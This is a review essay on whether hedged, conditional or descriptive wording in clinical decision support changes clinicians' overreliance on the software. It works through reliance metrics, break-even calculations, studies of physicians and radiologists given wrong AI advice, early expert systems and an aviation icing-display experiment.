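# Hedged and conditional wording in clinical decision support, and whether it changes what clinicians do

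## What hedged and conditional advice looks like, and what overreliance is

A clinical decision support system (CDSS) is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice about diagnosis or treatment. Older instruments, such as laboratory analysers, supply a reading and leave the clinician to interpret it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) argues that decision support differs from these instruments because it supplies interpretations, suggested diagnoses and risk estimates, which feed directly into the clinician's reasoning.

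Clinical decision support mostly reaches clinicians as words. A list of possible diagnoses appears beside the patient's record. An electrocardiograph, which records the heart's electrical activity, prints an interpretation such as "atrial fibrillation" (an irregular rhythm) above the tracing. Prescribing software interrupts an order with an alert. A doctor types a question into a chatbot and gets several paragraphs back.

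The options an alert gives for responding matter as well as its wording. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, built a simulated prescribing system whose alerts gave a general warning about the type of error and then the details. To get past an alert, the user had to remove the medicine or enter a reason for keeping it. Such an alert favours removing the medicine even if its text only describes a problem, so a fair comparison of two wordings has to keep the response options the same.

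Designers of such a system can soften its wording, and device regulation gives manufacturers their own reasons to do so. The value to patients depends on whether softer wording makes clinicians less likely to follow wrong advice, and on how much correct advice it leads them to disregard.

### One patient, six wordings

Take a 58-year-old woman who had a hip replaced ten days ago and now arrives short of breath, with a heart rate of 112. Her doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung. A missed clot can kill her. The usual scan is CT pulmonary angiography, which shows the vessels with the help of injected dye and exposes her to radiation. The software could word its output in any of these ways:

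| Wording | On the screen | What it names | What softens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitive | "Pulmonary embolism." | A finding | Nothing |
| Directive | "Order CT pulmonary angiography." | An action | Nothing |
| Descriptive | "Risk pattern for pulmonary embolism detected: fast heart rate, recent surgery." | A finding | Nothing, but no action follows |
| Hedged | "Possible pulmonary embolism." | A finding | A word that lowers the certainty |
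| Soft recommendation | "Consider CT pulmonary angiography." | An action | A verb that offers the action |
| Conditional | "Consider CT pulmonary angiography if the Wells score is above 4." | An action | The verb and a condition |

The labels overlap. "Pulmonary embolism" is definitive because nothing qualifies it, and descriptive because it names no action. The outputs in the table differ both in what they name and in how firmly they name it. An experimenter who replaces "Order CT pulmonary angiography" with "Possible pulmonary embolism" has changed both, so any difference in what clinicians do could come from either change or from the two together.

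Whether the condition in the conditional wording holds for this patient depends on the doctor's own opinion, even though it reads like a fact to look up. The Wells score adds up points at the bedside for features that make an embolism more likely. This patient has 3 points, 1.5 for a heart rate above 100 and 1.5 for surgery in the past four weeks. The score adds another 3 if the doctor thinks an embolism is likelier than the alternatives. Assuming no other item applies, the total is then 6 and the condition holds; otherwise it stays at 3 and the condition fails.

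"Consider X if Y is present" therefore combines a soft recommendation with a condition, and it may not state a probability. The software could show the same sentence for a patient whose risk it puts at 3% and for another at 60%, because the sentence restates a rule about patients in general. A doctor may still infer something from the fact that it appeared. The sentence also leaves out what to do at a score of 4 or below. The usual next step is a blood test called D-dimer, which can make the scan unnecessary, but a hurried reader could take "if" to mean "only if" and stop there. Putting "Possible pulmonary embolism" in front would add a hedge, and researchers would then have to separate its effect from the effects of the soft recommendation and the condition.

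### Following the software too far, or not far enough

Automation bias means giving automated advice more weight than the other evidence warrants, for example when a doctor reads "pulmonary embolism" on the screen and stops thinking about the fever and cough that point to pneumonia. Lyell and colleagues use a definition that treats it as a habit of mind, in which the automated cue becomes "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

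The habit leads to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, the clinician follows automated advice that is wrong, for example by starting blood thinners for a clot that is not there. In an omission error, she misses a problem because the software did not point it out, for example by sending home a patient who has a clot when no alert appears.

Lyell and colleagues tested for both omission and commission errors in one experiment. They gave 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree nine invented patients each, three with correct alerts, three with wrong alerts and three with no alerts. Every case contained one prescription that was unsafe for that patient. In the wrong-alert cases, no alert appeared for the unsafe drug and one appeared for a safe drug. A student who let the unsafe drug through made an omission error, and a student who dropped the safe one made a commission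 error. The cases without alerts provide a baseline. Students dropped a safe drug in 7.4% of those cases, against 64.3% of cases with a wrong alert, and only the difference can be attributed to the software.

Softer wording matters mainly for commission errors, because when no alert appears, there is no wording to soften. The exception is output that gives reassurance in words, such as "normal" printed above an abnormal tracing. A hedge there might keep the clinician looking.

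Overreliance is accepting wrong advice. Underreliance is rejecting right advice that would have corrected one's own error, as when a doctor who has settled on pneumonia dismisses a correct suggestion of pulmonary embolism. Underreliance deserves as much attention as overreliance, because any wording that makes doctors more sceptical risks producing it. In an older randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74%, a difference well within chance, while the model alone scored 92%. Access to accurate software therefore does not necessarily make doctors equally accurate. The trial does not prove that they rejected right answers, since some may never have asked the model the right question.

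Three further ideas recur in research on wording.

Anchoring means adjusting too little from the first answer one sees. A doctor who reads "pulmonary embolism" before examining the patient may put the risk at 50% when she would otherwise have said 20%. A hedge may not prevent this, because "possible pulmonary embolism" still makes her think of embolism first. Sánchez proposes a scale between two styles of using decision support. At one end, the clinician forms her own hypotheses first, treats the output as one piece of evidence and investigates any disagreement. At the other, she anchors on the output and defers to it when she disagrees. Sánchez does not claim to have observed two types of clinician.

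A framing effect occurs when presenting the same information differently leads to different decisions. For example, a doctor might order a scan after reading "1 in 10 patients like this has a clot" but skip it after reading "9 in 10 patients like this have no clot".

Calibration is how closely stated certainty matches how often the statement is true. If the software shows "30% risk of embolism" for 100 patients, about 30 of them should turn out to have one. Calibration can get worse after installation, and Sánchez cites a sepsis prediction model whose decline went unnoticed during routine hospital use. A hedge such as "possible" has no number attached, so nobody can check its calibration without first deciding what probability it stands for.

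### Three ways a softer wording might work

Suppose a softer wording does cut commission errors. It could do so by at least three routes, and each predicts different behaviour.

A hedge may signal lower certainty. If so, a doctor who reads "possible pulmonary embolism" thinks an embolism less likely than a doctor who reads "pulmonary embolism" does, and so acts on the output less often, even when it is right. Whether this helps depends largely on which outputs are hedged, as an invented example shows. In this example, 80 of 100 outputs are right and 20 are wrong, and doctors follow 90% of definitive outputs and 70% of hedged ones. With no hedges, they follow 72 right outputs and 18 wrong ones. If every output is hedged, they follow 56 right and 14 wrong, losing 16 pieces of good advice to avoid 4 bad ones. If only the 30 least certain outputs are hedged, and these include 15 of the 20 wrong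 ones, doctors follow 69 right outputs and 15 wrong ones, losing 3 pieces of good advice to avoid 3 bad ones.

Alternatively, "consider" may leave the decision open, making the advice easier to decline without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. On this account, doctors would give the same probability of embolism after "Consider CT pulmonary angiography" as after "Order CT pulmonary angiography". Fewer would order the scan after "Consider", however, and those who held back would be the ones who already had doubts. Whether patients benefit would depend on how good those doubts are, since the wording makes it as easy for a weak diagnostician to reject good advice as for a strong one to reject bad advice.

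A condition might also work by prompting the clinician to check a fact. If it does, we would expect her to open the record, count the points and take longer before deciding, then follow the advice if the condition holds and drop it if it fails. Unlike the other mechanisms, this one could screen out wrong advice and keep right advice even where the software's own certainty is a poor guide. But the fact has to distinguish right advice from wrong. If the software mistook pneumonia for an embolism because of a fast heart rate, the condition "if the heart rate is above 100" will hold and won't screen out the mistake.

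Older evidence on whether checking helps is mixed. Lyell and colleagues cite studies that link commission errors to looking up less of the information that could have exposed the bad advice, which supports prompting a check. They also cite studies in which some people opened everything they needed and still made the error, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". In their own experiment, students had easy access to a standard drug reference and were warned that alerts were occasionally incorrect and that they should always double-check, but they still made the errors. Since every student got that warning, the experiment cannot show how much it helped, only that a general caution at the start was not enough. A condition attached to a particular piece of advice is more specific and might work better.

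To tell these routes apart, a researcher needs the doctor's own probability estimate and some record of what she opened and for how long, in addition to whether she ordered the scan.

### Programs meant to advise: MYCIN and ATTENDING

Developers of medical software were considering both graded certainty and the open decision decades ago. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, recommended treatment for patients with bacterial infections. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) recalled in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that the specialists who supplied its rules described their inferences with words such as "suggests" or "lends credence to". The team converted these words into certainty factors, numbers between −1 and 1 that gave the strength of a rule's conclusion. When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors X and Y, the program combined them as X + Y(1 − X), so two rules at 0.4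 gave 0.64. It treated any conclusion at 0.2 or below as not known.

Certainty factors looked like probabilities, but Buchanan and Shortliffe conceded that most of them mixed likelihood with costs and benefits. For burn patients, for example, the rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that often kills and resists most common antibiotics, so that the program would give it enough attention when choosing a therapy. Today's hedges have the same ambiguity. "Cannot rule out pulmonary embolism" may mean that a clot is fairly likely, or that it is unlikely but too dangerous to ignore.

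The builders argued about this among themselves in emails from 1976. Bruce Buchanan admitted that it was hard to say precisely what "weakly suggestive" and "strongly suggestive" meant when the rules covered so many different things. Bill Clancey was unsure what separated 0.05 from 0.1. Jan Aikins expected specialists on the East Coast to disagree with Stanford's numbers, however carefully the team defined them.

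The exact numbers had little effect on treatment. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases with the certainty factors rounded to progressively coarser scales. Rounding to the nearest fifth left the recommended therapy unchanged in all ten. When the only values allowed were 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the therapy changed in only three. Buchanan and Shortliffe attributed this stability to the fact that one drug covers many organisms. A choice between scanning and not scanning has no similar overlap. The experiment also tested the program's arithmetic, and no physician read the output. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, later set out the limits of certainty factors and recommended belief networks, a similar representation with a firm basis in probability theory.

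In Perry Miller's ATTENDING system, the physician proposed a plan for managing a patient's anaesthetic, and the program critiqued it and discussed its risks and trade-offs. In *Medical Plan-Analysis* (1983), Miller contrasted this with programs that simulate a doctor's decisions and so end up "trying to tell a physician how to practice medicine". ATTENDING was then an experimental teaching tool for anaesthesia residents. In a companion paper, *ATTENDING* (1983), Miller suggested that critiquing might be more acceptable to clinicians and avoid some medicolegal drawbacks. He hoped doctors would accept such a program, but their acceptance would not show that they made fewer mistakes.

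Critiquing also changes when the advice arrives more than it softens the wording. ASTI 3, a later system described in *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* (2010), checks prescriptions against five guidelines on cardiovascular risk and generates a text explaining why the doctor should not prescribe a treatment that the guidelines do not recommend. The message is firm, but the doctor sees it after making her own choice, so the software's answer is less likely to anchor her judgment.

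## Measuring overreliance, and how large it is when advice is definite

How often clinicians agree with a system is a poor measure of how much they rely on it, because they may have reached the same conclusion on their own. A doctor who already suspects an embolism, reads "pulmonary embolism" on the screen and orders the scan might have ordered it anyway. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on how people use advice from AI systems, measures appropriate reliance only in cases where a person's first answer differed from the system's.

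### Two rates, one for right advice and one for wrong

To find those cases, researchers ask the clinician for an answer, show her the advice and let her answer again. Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 to sort the cases by who was right before the advice arrived. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their two definitions:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): among cases in which the clinician was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which her final answer is right.
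- Relative self-reliance (RSR): among cases in which the clinician was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which she keeps her right answer.

If a doctor starts with the wrong diagnosis in ten cases where the software is right, and corrects six of them, her RAIR is 0.6. If she starts with the right diagnosis in five cases where the software is wrong, and keeps four of them, her RSR is 0.8. Ideally both would be 1. A doctor who always adopts the software's answer has an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and one who never changes her mind has the reverse. The rate of commission errors among initially correct answers is 1 − RSR, and the rate of underreliance is 1 − RAIR.

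Researchers don't agree on names for these outcomes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, lists three labels for cases where a person starts out wrong and accepts right advice: "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and, confusingly, "beneficial over-reliance". The review also finds little research on whether the measures are valid across fields. Comparing the underlying counts from two studies is safer than comparing their reported "overreliance".

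Changing how a system presents its advice can move the two rates in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR by somewhere between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with explanations that listed features. They also lowered RSR by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that Schemmer's own experiment found that explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR. Neither experiment tested hedges. A designer who adds a hedge wants to raise RSR, which the examples lowered, and should expect RAIR to fall as a result.

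### When a hedge gains more right answers than it loses

Whether that trade is worth making depends on how often each kind of disagreement occurs. Let n1 be the number of cases in which the clinician is first wrong and the AI right, and n2 the number in which she is first right and the AI wrong. The advice adds n1 × RAIR right answers and destroys n2 × (1 − RSR) of them, so:

net gain in correct decisions = n1 × RAIR − n2 × (1 − RSR)

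Suppose a definitive wording has an RAIR of 0.64 and an RSR of 0.65, and a hedged wording of the same advice has an RAIR of 0.50 and an RSR of 0.80. The hedged figures are invented. The table applies both sets of figures to two hospitals, each with 200 disagreements.

| Disagreements | Definitive wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|
| n1 = 150, n2 = 50 | 96 − 17.5 = 78.5 | 75 − 10 = 65 |
| n1 = 60, n2 = 140 | 38.4 − 49 = −10.6 | 30 − 28 = 2 |

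At the first hospital, clinicians make 13.5 fewer correct decisions with hedged wording than with definitive wording. At the second, compared with having no software, they make 10.6 fewer correct decisions with definitive wording and 2 more with hedged wording.

The two wordings do equally well when their net gains are equal:

0.64 × n1 − 0.35 × n2 = 0.50 × n1 − 0.20 × n2

Collecting terms gives 0.14 × n1 = 0.15 × n2, so the break-even ratio n2/n1 is 0.14/0.15, or about 0.93. Hedged wording produces more correct decisions above that ratio, and definitive wording produces more below it. For any pair of wordings, the break-even ratio is the fall in RAIR divided by the rise in RSR.

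The ratio n2/n1 indicates whether the clinician or the software is more accurate. Here n1 is the number of cases only the software gets right, and n2 is the number only the clinician gets right. Cases both get right add equally to their scores, so the clinician is more accurate if n2 is larger than n1. A break-even ratio of 0.93 therefore means that attaching this hedge to every output helps on balance only where the software is barely more accurate than its users, or less accurate. A designer who hedges only the least certain outputs should apply the formula to those outputs alone. The software is wrong more often there, so n2/n1 is higher and the hedge is more likely to help.

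These calculations treat every correct decision as equally valuable, which is rarely true in medicine. Let w be the harm of losing a right answer divided by the benefit of gaining one. The break-even ratio becomes 0.14/(0.15 × w). If w is 3, the ratio falls to 0.31 and the better wording at the first hospital changes from definitive to hedged, with the definitive wording scoring 96 − 52.5 = 43.5 and the hedged wording 75 − 30 = 45. If w is 0.4, the ratio rises to 2.33 and the two wordings tie at 18.8 at the second hospital.

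The value of w depends largely on the direction of the software's mistakes. If it wrongly reports embolisms, a doctor who defers to a wrong output orders a needless scan, whereas one who accepts a right output may save a life, so w is well below 1. If it wrongly reports "no embolism", deferring to it can kill the patient, and w may be far above 1. The same hedge could therefore be a mistake when the software reports an embolism and sensible when it reports none.

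### Forty-six physicians and a system that was usually right

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both rates among physicians. The figures in the example's definitive wording come from this study. They recruited 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer chosen by CORA, a system that retrieves passages from guidelines and a textbook and passes them to a language model. The advice was a single unhedged answer option, shown with the passages CORA had cited. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

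Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. RAIR was 64.3% and RSR 64.6%, so physicians who had been right gave up their answer in about a third of the cases where CORA was wrong. The published counts allow a full reconstruction of the 736 decisions:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician first right | 473 cases, 467 still right at the end | 48 cases, 31 still right |
| Physician first wrong | 171 cases, 110 corrected | 44 cases, none corrected |

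With n1 = 171 and n2 = 48, the formula gives a gain of 110 − 17 = 93 correct decisions, but the actual gain was 87. The difference comes from six cases in the top left of the table, where the physician and CORA had agreed on the right answer and the physician then changed to a wrong one. Neither RAIR nor RSR covers such cases. There are few of them here, but hedging might add more, since describing the physician's own answer as "possible" could make her doubt it.

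CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%), a higher rate than the physicians achieved with or without it. The ratio n2/n1 is therefore only 0.28. If hedging every answer had changed the rates to the invented 0.50 and 0.80, the gain by the formula would have dropped from 93 to about 76. Losing a right answer would have to be more than three times as bad as gaining one is good for that hedging to be worthwhile. Better software strengthens the case against blanket hedging. CORA in this study ran on Llama-4 Scout, which the researchers chose because a clinic could host it on its own machines. With GPT-5, a stronger model from 2025, the system answered 93.0% of their benchmark questions correctly.

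Chanda and colleagues interpret the two rates as evidence that physicians could tell good advice from bad, since blind deference would produce a high RAIR and an RSR near zero. That is a fair inference, but a physician who is wrong is often also unsure, and unsure people change their minds more easily whatever the quality of the advice. The researchers did not record how confident physicians were before they saw CORA's answer, so they cannot distinguish good judgment about the advice from ordinary self-doubt. They also acknowledge that some physicians would have changed an answer simply because they had a second chance at the question.

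The cited passages made a large difference. When CORA was right and the physician wrong, physicians adopted the right answer in 93 of 121 cases if they thought at least one passage supported it, and in 17 of 50 if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they did. The second comparison rests on 48 decisions, and the researchers did not randomly assign the quality of the citations. Physicians already inclined to accept an answer may also rate its sources more favorably, despite instructions to rate them independently. Still, citing a source may make an answer seem firmer, so an experimenter who hedges the answer but leaves the citations in place may be softening only part of the message.

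### Experiments with planted errors

CORA's mistakes occurred naturally. Most experiments on automation bias plant them, because competent software is wrong too seldom to study otherwise.

Research on overreliance is much older than language models. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published a systematic review of automation bias in 2012. Lyell and colleagues describe a separate experiment by Goddard and colleagues in which general practitioners chose drugs for invented patients, and wrong advice led them to change a significant number of right answers to wrong ones. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease, cites a study in which clinicians accepted wrong computer readings of electrocardiograms in a quarter of cases.

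For Sánchez, the clearest experimental estimate comes from Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard code for how suspicious a breast finding looks. They believed a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

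The advice was definite, since the software suggested a category without stating any confidence. Some categories are themselves hedged, such as category 3, which means "probably benign", but the software did not qualify its choice of category. The drop of about 60 points among inexperienced readers is larger than the harm done by wrong advice, because it compares wrong advice with right advice. It therefore includes the help readers lost as well as the errors the software led them to make. Isolating the harm would require knowing how the same readers rate the same mammograms with no suggestion. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use produce, and that no patient depended on the readings.

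Sánchez cites another experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount with either label. This makes it more likely that findings about how people respond to hedged advice from one another also apply to software, though it does not prove it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the best-known result with a language model, often summarised as a fall in accuracy from 84.9% to 73.3%. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians were offered unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six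 cases. Blinded assessors scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps proposed.

The two percentages are the average scores of separate groups, both of which had access to advice, so the difference between them is not a drop in any individual physician's accuracy. The raw gap is 11.6 points, or 14.0 after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians with unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, against 76.1% for those with altered advice. These averages include three cases in which neither group's advice was altered. If all the harm occurred in the other three, a loss of 14 points overall means an average loss of about 28 points in those cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong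 advice was probably even larger.

This trial is weaker evidence about definite wording than the mammogram study. The advice was ChatGPT's own prose, which can contain hedges, with errors added. The groups differed in whether the advice was wrong, and the researchers did not set out to vary how certain it sounded.

### When following the label hides the evidence

The clinicians in these experiments never learned whether the advice was right. In practice, a doctor who sees many patients over months might discover that her software is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this possibility with 223 physicians in two experiments.

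In the first, 105 physicians treated 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as "highly sensitive" to a new drug and half as "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians nevertheless treated 89.3% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 55.7% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50. Their average rating was almost correct for the "lowly sensitive" group, at 51, but too high for the "highly sensitive" group, at 69.5.

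The second experiment, with 118 other physicians, used a drug that had no effect, as 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians gave it to 78.3% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 36.8% of the rest. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 0.

Part of the explanation is that physicians who follow a label see little evidence against it. A physician who treats 89% of 30 patients leaves about three untreated, too few to show how patients do without the drug. This explanation is incomplete, because in the second experiment the average physician left about 19 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated, saw most of them recover, and still judged the drug moderately effective. Opinions about AI did not explain it either. In the first experiment, physicians who considered the classification more reliable,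 or who liked AI more in general, were no more influenced by the labels than the others.

The labels were definite statements about a property of the patient and gave no instructions, yet they changed what physicians did by 34 percentage points in one experiment and 42 in the other. A message can evidently do harm without telling physicians what to do. As Vinas and colleagues accept, the physicians' behaviour is partly defensible. The disease was invented, so they had no knowledge of their own to weigh against the label, and nobody had told them that the system was untested. But these reasons justify the treatment decisions better than the ratings at the end, when the physicians had 60 outcomes to draw on.

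### Whether experience or training protects

In studies of medical images, more experienced readers are generally less misled by wrong advice. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study did much better than the inexperienced, but they still misrated more than half of the images. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without an AI system's marks, some of which wrongly labeled harmless features as aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst). Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 scans with such false marks unremarkable when they read without the AI, and only 7 of 30 with it. Readers of moderate experience went from 18 to 14, and the very experienced stayed at 19. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk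 Estimates* found a similar pattern among 20 radiology residents who read written descriptions of breast images. More advanced training was strongly protective (odds ratio 0.09), but according to the paper, the sample is so small that the result needs confirmation.

The epidemiologist Massimo Ciccozzi, who co-wrote a letter in the journal *NEJM AI*, has made the opposite claim. According to the Italian news agency LaPresse, he said that physicians with over ten years' experience were more vulnerable than younger colleagues in a trial with the same headline figures as the one in Pakistan. The Pakistan trial had 44 participants in two groups, so any comparison by experience involves too few people to conclude that experience makes doctors more gullible. The tasks also differ, and experience may protect people mainly where advice is quick to check. An experienced radiologist can look at the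 marked vessel and see that nothing is wrong with it, but checking a diagnosis in a written case means reasoning through the case again.

These differences matter for wording because the net gain depends on the user as well as the software. Inexperienced readers are wrong more often, which raises n1 and makes correct advice more valuable to them, but they also abandon their own correct answers more readily. A hedge could therefore help consultants and harm juniors, or the reverse, and an average over both groups would hide the difference.

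All 44 physicians in the Pakistan trial had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. Sánchez notes that without an untrained group, the trial cannot show whether the course reduced the harm, had no effect or made things worse. LaPresse quotes Francesco Branda, the letter's other author, as saying that training can expose doctors further by giving them a sense of competence. That is possible, but this trial could not have detected it without an untrained group for comparison.

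### What a fair test of wording needs

These experiments measured how far clinicians followed wrong advice that sounded definite, or at least was not deliberately softened. None compared two wordings of the same advice. A trial of whether softer wording helps needs a baseline without advice, cases in which the advice is wrong, and versions of the advice that differ only in how softly they are worded.

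Several of the experiments lack the baseline:

| Experiment | Form of the advice | What wrong advice is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues | Alert about a drug | The same students' cases without alerts |
| Dratsch and colleagues | A BI-RADS category | Mammograms with a right category |
| The trial in Pakistan | ChatGPT's prose | A group with unaltered advice |
| Vinas and colleagues | "Highly" or "lowly sensitive" | Patients with the other label |
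| Chanda and colleagues | One answer option with sources | The physician's own first answer |
| The aneurysm study | Marks on the scan | The same scans read without AI |

A trial without a baseline can show that hedged advice does less harm than definite advice, but not whether either is better than no advice. In an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students working without alerts let an unsafe drug through in 49.1% of cases. Correct alerts cut that to 8.3%, but it rose to 77.8% when the alerts were wrong and left the unsafe drug unflagged. Wording that taught students to ignore alerts would risk losing much of the benefit of correct alerts, and could do little to prevent the errors students made when the unsafe drug wasn't flagged.

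Planting wrong advice is unavoidable, and the planted errors should be ones the software might really make. Clinicians will catch absurd errors under any wording, so the trial will find no difference between wordings. If the errors are too frequent, clinicians may notice and start to distrust all the advice, which could make a hedge look unnecessary. The researcher should report RAIR and RSR separately and calculate the net gain with the n1 and n2 expected in practice. Overall accuracy in a trial where half the advice is wrong is a poor guide to accuracy in practice, because no hospital would buy software that was wrong that often.

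It is difficult to change how certain advice sounds while holding everything else constant. "Order CT pulmonary angiography" and "Consider CT pulmonary angiography" differ by one verb, but "Pulmonary embolism" and "Possible pulmonary embolism; clinical correlation advised" also differ in length and in an added instruction. Researchers should keep the advice's position on the screen, its timing, the sources shown and the response buttons identical, and randomly assign the wording each clinician sees for each case.

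The researcher must also decide which outputs to hedge. If every output in one group is hedged, the trial measures the effect of the wording. If only the uncertain outputs are hedged, clinicians can also use the hedges to identify advice that is more likely to be wrong. Any benefit may then come from that information, which a percentage or a coloured flag might have conveyed equally well. Both designs are reasonable, but they test different questions, so a result from one does not settle the question tested by the other.

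### How many clinicians a trial needs

Suppose clinicians follow wrong advice in 35% of cases under definitive wording, roughly the rate at which the dermatology physicians gave up right answers, and a researcher wants to detect a reduction to 25%. By convention she accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of finding the effect if it exists. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of decisions per group:

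(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.35 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.35 − 0.25)² ≈ 326

That assumes 326 independent decisions. Decisions by the same clinician are not independent, because a doctor who trusts the advice in one case tends to trust it in others. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation that comes from differences between clinicians. If it is 0.1 and each clinician sees five cases with wrong advice, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4, to about 456. At five decisions per clinician, that requires 92 clinicians in each group, or 184 in all.

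Reporting RSR requires more clinicians, since only cases that the clinician first got right count towards it. In the dermatology study, physicians had first been right in 48 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong. At that rate, five planted errors yield about 2.6 usable decisions per clinician, and each group needs around 145 clinicians. With natural errors alone, sixteen questions produced about one usable decision per physician, so each group would need more than 310.

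The trial in Pakistan, with 44 physicians, was much smaller than this. A wording trial of the same size that gave every physician wrong advice in three of six cases would yield 132 decisions with wrong advice in total, less than half the number needed for one group. Showing each clinician both wordings, on different cases, would reduce the sample needed because each clinician could be compared with herself. But a clinician who sees "order" on one screen and "consider" on the next might notice the contrast and read more into it than she would at work.

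Detecting the harm from a hedge can take many more decisions than detecting its benefit. A trial needs about 193 decisions per group in which the clinician was first wrong and the advice right to detect a fall in RAIR from 64% to 50%. To detect a fall from 64% to 59%, it needs about 1,480, before adjusting for repeated decisions by the same clinician. Yet a fall that small can outweigh the benefit. The dermatology study had 171 disagreements in which the advice was right and 48 in which the clinician was first right. With those numbers, cutting commission errors by ten percentage points would save about 5 right answers, while lowering RAIR by five points would lose about 9. A trial with 92 clinicians per group could therefore find fewer commission errors and miss a larger loss of right answers.

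## Telling clinicians what to do or describing what was found

The idea that software should describe a problem and leave the response to its user comes largely from aviation, where researchers compared displays that report a state with displays that command an action. For the patient with a suspected embolism, the first kind would read "Risk pattern for pulmonary embolism detected" and the second "Order CT pulmonary angiography". Device regulators draw a similar distinction between offering options and giving directives.

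A pilot or doctor who learns only what the software detected still has to decide what to do, and may notice while deciding that something does not fit. A command removes that step. This saves time if the command is right, but it also removes a chance to catch the error when the command is wrong.

### Ice on the wing or ice on the tail

Crocoll and Coury compared status information with recommendations in 1990. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) made the same comparison in a flight simulator, using icing as the problem. Ice can make either the wing or the tailplane stall. Pilots recover from a wing stall by pushing the nose down and from a tailplane stall by pulling back, so mistaking one for the other makes the stall worse.

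*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), which Sarter co-wrote, describes the experiment. Of the 27 commercial pilots, nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. Each pilot flew 20 approaches, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The simulator reproduced the shaking of the airframe and controls, so pilots had some evidence besides the displays. The displays were right 70% of the time.

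Both displays improved performance over no aid when their information was right and worsened it when their information was wrong. For example, Bragg and colleagues report stall rates of 30% with no aid, 18% with right information and 89% with wrong information, without separating the two displays. If those rates held on every approach, an aid that was right 70% of the time would lead to stalls on about 39% of approaches (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89). It would need to be right about 83% of the time to match the 30% rate with no aid. The 83% figure is a rough guide, because pilots would probably follow a more reliable aid more readily and so do worse when it was wrong.

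Sarter and Schroeder reported that the wrong information was particularly harmful both with command displays and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. They concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk fields, including medicine, unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

With nine pilots in each group, a few unusually trusting pilots could have shifted the comparison. The status display also came close to naming an action, since a trained pilot who reads that the ice is on the tail knows which recovery to use. That may be why wrong status information still did so much harm. Pilots would also have struggled to check the information in a real aircraft. In a survey by the same research group, 93% of 386 regional airline pilots said they relied mainly on looking for ice, but they cannot see the tailplane from the cockpit.

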